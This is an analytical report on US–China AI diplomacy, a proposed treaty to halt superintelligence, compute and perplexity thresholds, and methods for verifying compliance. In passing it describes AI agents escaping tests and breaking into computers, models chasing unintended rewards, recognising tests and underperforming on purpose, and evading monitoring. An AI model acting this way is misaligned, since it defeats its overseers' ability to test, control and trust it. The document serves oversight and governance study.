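A lesser-known agreement of 1971 is closer to what the two governments need. In it the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They could agree on that because a nuclear detonation is unmistakable and both had every reason to explain one. Some invented AI examples are harder:

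| Incident | Why the other government would want to know | Why the first government might keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes from a company's test and breaks into foreign computers | It might take the intrusion for an attack | The details would reveal what the company is testing |
| Thieves copy the weights of a model that is good at hacking | It could repair its systems before the thieves use the model | Its spies might look for the thieves in order to get the model |
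| A military drone opens fire without an order | It might retaliate | The report would expose a weakness in the weapon |
| Criminals attack hospitals with a model that anyone can download | Its own hospitals could be next | The developer may be one of the country's leading companies |

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, warns that a government could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, the danger in the first row. Something similar has already happened between companies, when models in an internal OpenAI test carried out a real break-in. If such an agent broke into a Chinese power company, an American message saying that nobody had ordered the break-in would calm Beijing only if Beijing believed it. Soviet forces could watch the American aircraft in 1967, but a message about an AI agent would need technical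 evidence to be convincing, such as the servers the agent was using and samples of its code. That evidence would help China stop the agent, but China would also learn something from it about how the agent works, which is the transparency–security trade-off again.

An AI version of the Incidents at Sea agreement would also need rules of conduct, for instance that neither government sends autonomous agents into the other's hospitals or electricity grid. Breaches would be about as hard to prove as breaches of the 2015 hacking pledge, because an AI agent, unlike a warship flying a flag, can hide its origin.

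Talks also need officials with both expertise and authority. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments and concludes that leaders who endorse talks without building institutions that have both will get "a channel, not a process". CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, knows the most about evaluating frontier models but cannot block a release. The White House removed its new director four days into the job in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. The US Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little experience in AI. In China, many agencies share responsibility for AI, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

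### What should the talks try to achieve?

Most American analysts support some kind of dialogue, but they disagree about what it should produce. McGuire thinks China cannot bargain in good faith as long as it believes it can catch up. McGuire argues that Beijing cares more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. China has also never experienced anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which McGuire credits with making the superpowers serious about agreements. McGuire therefore recommends confining talks to safety and applying "maximum pressure" through export controls until China has reason to fear American models and wants limits on them.

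The history supports part of McGuire's account. The threat of sanctions helped produce the 2015 hacking pledge, and Chinese hackers later returned to stealing trade secrets. But China also agreed in 2013 to phase down HFCs, whose production its own factories dominated, without being frightened by a catastrophe or a large American lead. The account explains Chinese behaviour better on security than on subjects where China expects to gain from a common rule.

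McGuire also predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. Bessent's announcement looks like a weak counterexample, because the Chinese account does not confirm it and a promise to have a person launch major operations gives up hardly any military advantage.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. They don't want a negotiation, and they say the parties should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms", though red lines might come later if trust grows. They criticise McGuire for wanting an arms-control deal, but McGuire also advises against seeking one now, so the disagreement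 is about what the talks should prepare for.

A practical difficulty with their plan is that the United States can't readily share the test it would most like Chinese developers to run. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a test of models' hacking abilities and keeps it classified, because a published threshold might reveal what American agencies can do. Biological and chemical risks may be easier to start with, since neither government wants third parties to get help with such weapons.

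Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes a related idea he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer to protect its own people, whatever the other does. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, a government should want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, and some tests for a dangerous ability come close to instructions for building it, so officials would often have to guess whether a technique is safe to share.

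Sheehan's better argument is that if neither government knows what precautions the other takes, each will assume the worst and race harder. American officials cannot take Chinese assurances on trust, but after several hours of detailed discussion they can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan also thinks the United States could learn from China's four years of experience with compulsory registration and testing of models. Sheehan admits that parallel action may not be enough. It works for dangers that each country would want to prevent anyway, but much less well where one country gains an advantage by taking the risk.

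Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, wants the governments to go further and set up a way to manage crises and define red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biological risks, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote the proposal, think it exceeds what the next phase can deliver. The incident channel from the September summit has since brought the governments a little closer to Triolo's proposal, because it is a tool for managing crises. They still have no red lines, so each must guess which events the other would regard as intolerable.

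The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, distinguishes between holding talks on AI and accepting limits on it. Its *AI Dialogue with China* uses two earlier treaties to show the dangers of accepting limits. Signatories to the 1922 naval treaty designed their fleets around its limits, and Japan then withdrew and built the ships it wanted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it. R Street expects both problems with AI, where "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage".

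The naval example is weaker than it looks because Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, but the treaty bound it until the end of 1936. The other parties had two years' warning and used some of that time to build ships. The biological weapons case is the better parallel for AI because nobody could see the cheating, but the United States lost less than R Street implies, since it had already given up germ weapons for its own reasons. R Street also praises the hotline as an example of talk without constraint, although the two governments had to sign a memorandum to create it. R Street's real objection is to limits on development, which a signed definition of an AI incident need not contain.

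### Views from China

The Chinese scholars whose views aisafetychina collected in May 2026 mostly seem closer to Triolo and Sheehan than to McGuire. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow projects, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models, rehearsals for an AI accident, and a shared vocabulary. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and so would extend the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia and work out mutually acceptable red lines.

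Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets firmer conditions. China would share incident reports and testing methods if the United States did the same, but would not let itself be "folded passively" into rules written by Washington alone. Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The United States has restricted or considered restricting all three, so Cai is politely putting export controls back on the agenda.

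Scholars at Chinese state universities do not speak for the government, but they seldom contradict it in public. Their interest in accidents and non-state actors is some evidence against the claim that China wants only chips. The evidence would be stronger if China's delegations expressed the same interest in private. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. Open channels do reduce the risk of misunderstandings, but talking does not by itself make a model safer.

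In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's November agenda comes close to this, but exchanging best practices does not require developers to follow them.

### Chips for safety

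American authors who address the question agree that Washington should not loosen chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. The Carnegie Endowment urges the government to reject any such bargain in 2026, as it did in 2024. Sheehan argues that safety work needs sustained effort, and that a country that does it only as a concession will do it badly. He says "we should walk away" if Chinese officials want only such a bargain.

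Timing is also a problem, because China would receive the chips at once and could use them for years, but could drop or quietly ignore its promise at any time. Rented computing power would suit a trade better, because the United States could cut it off. When officials license overseas data centres to serve Chinese companies, they could in principle attach safety conditions, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release.

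The case for some kind of link is that a bargain has to offer both sides something. China has asked for chips, which Washington has kept out of the talks, and for limits on American AI, which Trump has refused. That leaves information, which is roughly what the two governments have agreed to exchange. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the surplus from cooperation is small, so it can support only promises that neither side is much tempted to break.

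MacCarthy and Schonander want the safety talks kept entirely separate from the contest over chips, and they warn against using the talks to limit what Chinese models can do. China does not accept this separation. Its commerce ministry treats the computing rule as a breach of what the presidents agreed, although no published commitment mentions export controls.

### What would settle the disagreement

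The new rule will partly test McGuire's strategy. A person familiar with Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects that losing all overseas computing power would lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If Chinese models fall well behind and Beijing then offers limits that it refused in 2026, McGuire will have been right. If Huawei's chips fill the gap, the United States will have used up a source of bargaining power and gained only some time. China could also fall behind and leave the talks, which would suggest that weakness makes it more suspicious.

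Sheehan's approach would gain support if Chinese developers started testing for particular dangers soon after their experts had discussed them with Americans, with no concession in return. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that China had begun to invest more in AI safety before the new talks started, so a general increase in safety work would prove little. Better evidence would be one country adopting a specific method from the other.

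The incident channel can be tested soonest. The two governments could publish a list of reportable incidents, name the offices that answer, and run an exercise, all without limiting either country's models. A real incident would be a better test. If the government responsible for a runaway agent or a stolen model gave the first warning, before the victims had worked it out, that would be good evidence that rivals can manage such crises together. A first warning from a newspaper would instead support R Street and McGuire's side of the argument.

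## A proposed US–China-led agreement to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter draft agreement, which would limit what the United States, China and other countries may build. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers training, chips, research, exports and enforcement, and gives numbers for most of its limits. It is the most detailed text of its kind. No government has endorsed it, and the researchers concede in their commentary that the political will for it does not exist.

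The draft uses "superintelligence" in the strong sense of an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so the draft would stop progress well short of it until researchers can show they know how to make one safe, which could take decades.

### Why the draft starts with two countries

Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so no halt could work without both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they would probably have a couple of years before others caught up. Under the proposal, the two governments would therefore found a coalition and bring in other countries with offers of security and supervised computing power, or with sanctions.

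An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus. Other countries could join the coalition without getting a vote on the council. Two countries could therefore veto a decision, compared with 128 in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but those two have the most to lose from a limit on AI. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special problem because its status is disputed. The draft suggests copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

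### What the draft forbids

The main limits apply to the number of operations used to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | reported in advance with all code and data; approved methods only; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | banned |

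The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, unless a council member objected. People could also keep using existing models.

To make the limits enforceable, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and put it in a registered facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. By comparison, the American rule on rented chips allows a Chinese company 757 H100s. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories it could not monitor would have to stop making them.

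Developers can also improve a model by finding better methods, without using more chips, so the draft bans research that advances general AI or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough for governments to interview. Countries outside the coalition would get neither AI chips nor the machines to make them. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means.

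Some of these details differ between versions. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a limit of eight H100s per unregistered cluster and an international agency to run the system. The version on the If Anyone Builds It book website also relies on an international agency. A developer may proceed if the agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. In the version with American and Chinese inspectors, a lack of reply counts as a refusal. That rule is safer for preventing a dangerous model, but it would also let either government hold up the other's medium-sized projects for commercial reasons.

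### Why the limit is so low

The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run would stop AI developers almost at once, whereas diplomats in 1974 set the 150-kiloton limit high enough for weapons development to continue. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, and by mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher than the draft's limit, and California's threshold for a "frontier model" is a hundred times higher.

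In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI concedes that nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would take. It compares developers to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead and so should brake now. It also expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and better methods to make a model of any given size more capable in that time. A low limit leaves a margin for those improvements and for some illegal research afterwards. But small runs are easier to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000.

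The effect of better methods is simple to calculate. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of g every year, the time until a model that now takes C₁ operations takes only C₂ is

t = log(C₁/C₂) / log g

For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today and a limit of 10²⁴, C₁/C₂ is 100:

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years until the model fits under the limit | What 10²⁴ operations can do after two years, in today's operations |
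|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.2 | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10²⁶ |

Scher and colleagues use a published estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and MIRI's post adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend. If it fell sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need only 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. The limit on unregistered chips would also become less effective. Even at the threefold rate, what takes 16 H100s today would take less than one after three years, so inspectors would have to look for single chips.

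The ban on research is therefore at least as important as the limit on training. It would also have to work very well, because the draft envisages a halt of decades. Even if illegal research improved efficiency by only 1.5 times a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained within the limit in a little over 11 years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

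The coalition could lower the limit as methods improved if both council members agreed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it alone, but only for 30 days. A government whose companies had found a better method would have a reason to let the emergency limit lapse.

### What the models of 2026 do to the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is California's threshold for a frontier model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many had taken far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). That a leading developer's models fall below California's threshold supports MIRI's decision to set a much lower limit of 10²⁴ operations. It also reduces the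 margin that limit provides, because a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 could be matched within the limit about 15 months later if training efficiency improved sixfold a year.

Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The draft counts the operations in both stages, so a developer could not avoid the limit by moving work from one to the other. However, the limit would still miss improvements that come from using the same number of operations more effectively.

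The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep using. MIRI judged that the frontier models of late 2025 were not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", though possibly close. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. By November 2026 OpenAI was reporting "meaningful design contributions" from AI to its newest models. If a halt began now and left those models running, secret projects could use them as capable research assistants. To prevent that, the agreement would need the more invasive controls on use that its drafters wanted to avoid.

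### Limiting a named capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose instead to limit the number of operations used in training, because a developer can count these in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Some developers have named AI abilities they consider intolerable without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One way to test for this is to have novices attempt a harmless simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, let only some of them use the model, and compare how often each group succeeds.

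A limit of this kind would suit a deal between rivals better if it covered pathogens rather than hacking. A government with its own biologists gains little from a model that teaches novices about pathogens, but governments want hacking tools for themselves.

In either case, the test comes after training, when thieves may already be able to steal the weights. A model can also fail a test because the testers prompted it poorly, so failing is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than passing is that it has one. Governments could therefore use tests to decide which models a company may release, but they would need some other limit to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model.

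### OpenAI's yardstick

Two weeks before Kaplan's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limiting something between computing power and measured abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends comparing models by how well they predict text they have not seen before. For a test text of N tokens, which are words or parts of words, the pretraining loss is

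L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power L, and lower values are better. OpenAI reports L, which it calls log-perplexity.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A newer model began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which. A small difference in loss can therefore mean a large difference in ability. Pachocki also thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, faster than researchers learn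 to monitor the results.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. For the first limit, they would have to show that they could still monitor their models. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, without knowing whether its rivals applied similar standards.

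The proposal does not specify a figure for the first limit or who would enforce it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that Pachocki had not specified the safety milestone or who would verify it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

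Perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on operations. If a developer finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a sixth of the computing power, the number of operations falls but the perplexity stays the same. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rated perplexity well above compute for this reason, in a comment Zvi quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

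### Kaplan's objections

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability. ITHome gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
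| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three of Anthropic's models had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with larger pretraining runs behaved somewhat better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because more capable models are also better at recognizing tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's further worry that companies could use the time a limit gave them to find better training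 methods.

The measure would also be easy to manipulate. OpenAI calculated its models' losses on its own internal code, which other companies cannot see, and Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test texts and training data. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to appear less capable. It could train the model on less of the kind of text used in the test, while keeping most of the abilities customers pay for. An agreed secret test would make this harder, but someone would have to run it on each country's unreleased models.

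*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has an aim close to Pachocki's, which is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. According to ITHome, Kaplan would combine measures including tests of general ability after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Pachocki, too, wrote of "perplexity and other measurements", so the two mainly disagree about how much weight to give perplexity.

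Kaplan's table makes a good case against relying on it alone. But a limit on general ability can be checked only after training, as with tests for a named capability, and the measurement is imprecise. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the original index, with a range of uncertainty from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, nobody could tell whether that model had exceeded it. American and Soviet officials argued for years over a similar uncertainty about the yields of nuclear tests. Unlike a warhead, a language model could also do badly in a test on purpose.

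A workable agreement would probably use a limit on computing operations to decide which projects inspectors must examine, and tests to decide what developers may do with the resulting models. Pretraining loss could serve as a warning sign between these two steps, since developers can forecast it from small experiments.

### Would the leader sign?

The agreement would preserve more of the American lead than Scher and colleagues suggest when they list its loss among their plan's drawbacks. American companies could keep running models trained before the agreement, on far more chips than China has, while Chinese companies could not train a new model large enough to catch up. The agreement would therefore freeze a gap that China expects to close. It would also require the United States to give up the chance to widen its lead, which President Trump has so far refused to do.

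The draft's answer is that superintelligence would also kill the people of the country that built it, so it is not a prize. In Coe and Vaynman's model, whether the deal needs monitoring can depend on whether leaders believe this. In the earlier invented example, successful cheating gained a state 5, and the deal needed a 10.5% chance of detection in each period. If a successful project also has a 10% chance of destroying the state, a loss of 20, the expected gain falls to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, and the deal holds without any monitoring. But if even one government thinks its own engineers can avoid the disaster, that government still expects to gain 5, and the deal needs monitoring again.

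Many Americans who want to slow AI development would first like a longer lead over China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. But Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington seems able to say how long a lead would be enough. Qian thinks that exaggerated accounts of China's strengths add to American anxiety, and that this anxiety would persist even if the lead grew.

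The United States may also lose less of its lead by slowing down than Amodei fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without first making a deal with China. This is a reasonable case for a modest slowdown, but not for a halt of decades, because a country that is a year behind will catch up with one that has stopped.

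### Secret projects, lost benefits and concentrated power

A hidden data centre could defeat the agreement. Scher and colleagues are confident that intelligence agencies can find sites with 10,000 or more H100s, but expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Under their assumptions about how efficiently the chips run, 100 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about four months. The plan relies on the research ban to keep such a run from producing anything dangerous, but Scher calls checking that ban one of its weak points. Scher and colleagues also accept that leaders might have to choose between the risk of a rival's secret project and the risk of abandoning the agreement.

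The lost benefits would be large and immediate. If the agreement had taken effect in November 2025, it would almost certainly have barred OpenAI from training the model behind its 2026 results in mathematics. Scher contrasts the market for CFCs, worth around $10 billion when governments restricted them, with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia alone in 2025. The first figure is annual sales and the second is a company's share value, but the economic resistance would clearly be far greater. Existing models and the exceptions for medicine and driving would preserve some of the benefits. Whether the rest are worth giving up depends on the chance of catastrophe, which many experts cited by Scher and colleagues put at around 10%. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 would think the agreement gives up far too much.

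Critics can also object that the agreement would concentrate power. Two governments would decide who may own AI chips and which research is legal, and they would track the researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, could gain permanent power. They suggest narrow legal powers and openness to protect against abuse. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off, the world would get the surveillance without avoiding much danger. And since the council acts by consensus, either member could keep the restrictions in place after they were no longer needed.

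### Enforcement by force

Scher and colleagues argue that because a single superintelligence could be enough to end humanity, the agreement must be stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb. In the August talk, Scher described options for dealing with violators that ranged from sanctions to destroying their infrastructure. The draft includes a dispute process meant to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions". Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

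That presumption is risky at such a low threshold. A university or small company in a country outside the coalition could cross it for about a million dollars with a model far weaker than those already in use. Sanctions or a demand to stop would be a proportionate response, but an air strike would not. Setting a second, much higher threshold for the use of force would reduce the risk of overreaction, though that threshold would have to fall as methods improved.

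The rule on registering chips makes force easier to use. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a country is less likely to cheat if others could quickly disable its data centres. But the register would also be a list of targets, so a government that feared an attack for some other reason would want to keep part of its computing power off it. This would look to its rival like preparation for a secret project. The transparency–security trade-off is therefore worse here than in an agreement where inspectors learn secrets only by accident.

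Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of force already exists without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the AI data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, rivals would sabotage its project. The rivals could begin by spying and covertly interfering with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

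Threatening to attack a rival's AI projects has the advantage of requiring no trust or signed agreement. However, nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas this approach would require a government to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers were doing. It might act too late to stop the project, or too early and start a war over a harmless system. Covert sabotage would be less dangerous than bombing, but the victim might mistake it for an ordinary fault or blame the wrong country. AI development may also become harder to stop this way if companies spread training over many sites or if advances come mainly from better methods.

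Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend clarifying the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres away from cities, and using inspections to reduce false alarms. Scher and colleagues would leave data centres where they are because they think others could probably shut them down without much harm to people nearby. That is plausible for a cyberattack or a cut power line, but less so for missiles.

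An agreement could make such a standoff safer by replacing each side's private guess with a published limit and an obligation to answer questions. The United States and China could threaten a small state that built a forbidden data centre. But the agreement would not make force credible against the United States and China themselves, the two countries that matter most, because both have nuclear weapons and either would hesitate to bomb the other. Between them, the agreement would depend on each government believing that it is safer with the halt than without it, and on whether each could check that the other was complying.

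## How compliance with limits on AI could be checked

*Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley of Western University in Canada, uses as a test case an agreement between the United States and China to tell each other in advance about every training run above a set size and let monitors follow it. Neither country would have to stop developing AI. AI companies and data centres would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical office would compare these records with an inventory of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. Daley thinks both governments might want such warnings if neither expected a small lead to last, but a government that hoped to turn its lead into a monopoly would have no reason to sign.

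*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least able to detect it, so good answers to three of the questions are worth little without the fourth.

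Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want checks that make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, because a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years. If a developer would normally use 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to ensure that it had fewer than 1,000 hidden from them.

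### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and TSMC does nearly all of the final packaging. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. There they would not have to count every chip. If a share f of the chips is missing and inspectors look for n of them at random, their chance of noticing is about

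P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of a data centre's chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone, whether the centre is supposed to have 10,000 chips or 100,000. Cameras and guarded exits would stop the owner from moving chips between inspections.

Chips could also report their own location. Several servers would each send a chip a signal and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from that server. This is accurate enough to show that a chip has moved to another continent, but the method works only if nobody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign.

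The chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, although it was not meant to include smaller sites.

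### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten compare what an observer could see at sites of different sizes:

| Size, in H100 equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
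| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single public study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the table applies only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

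A project that needs 100,000 chips would run ten times slower at a hidden site with 10,000, well short of the 100-fold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart aim for. In a year, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 12 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. If every new chip were registered, inspectors would only have to worry about chips hidden before the agreement began. Those chips would matter less each year under a rule that only requires declarations, because both countries would keep buying better ones, but they would keep their value for much longer under a halt. In either case, governments would benefit from starting a register before they need one.

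### Recording what the chips do

The most direct record would come from the chip itself. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved basic software, which could sign a certificate for each job stating which code and data it used. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put secret information into a chip and get out only an agreed result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

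These features have a poor record against determined attackers, and here the attacker might be the government that controls the building. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had been certified to a high security level. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

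Attached devices avoid part of this problem because both governments could agree on a simple, public design and fit it to chips already in use. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts would check whether it matched the declared job. But engineers would have to redesign the equipment that connects the chips to capture all of this traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording at a more accessible point, the link between a data centre and the outside world. These recordings would provide raw evidence, but inspectors would still need other methods to test whether a declaration was true.

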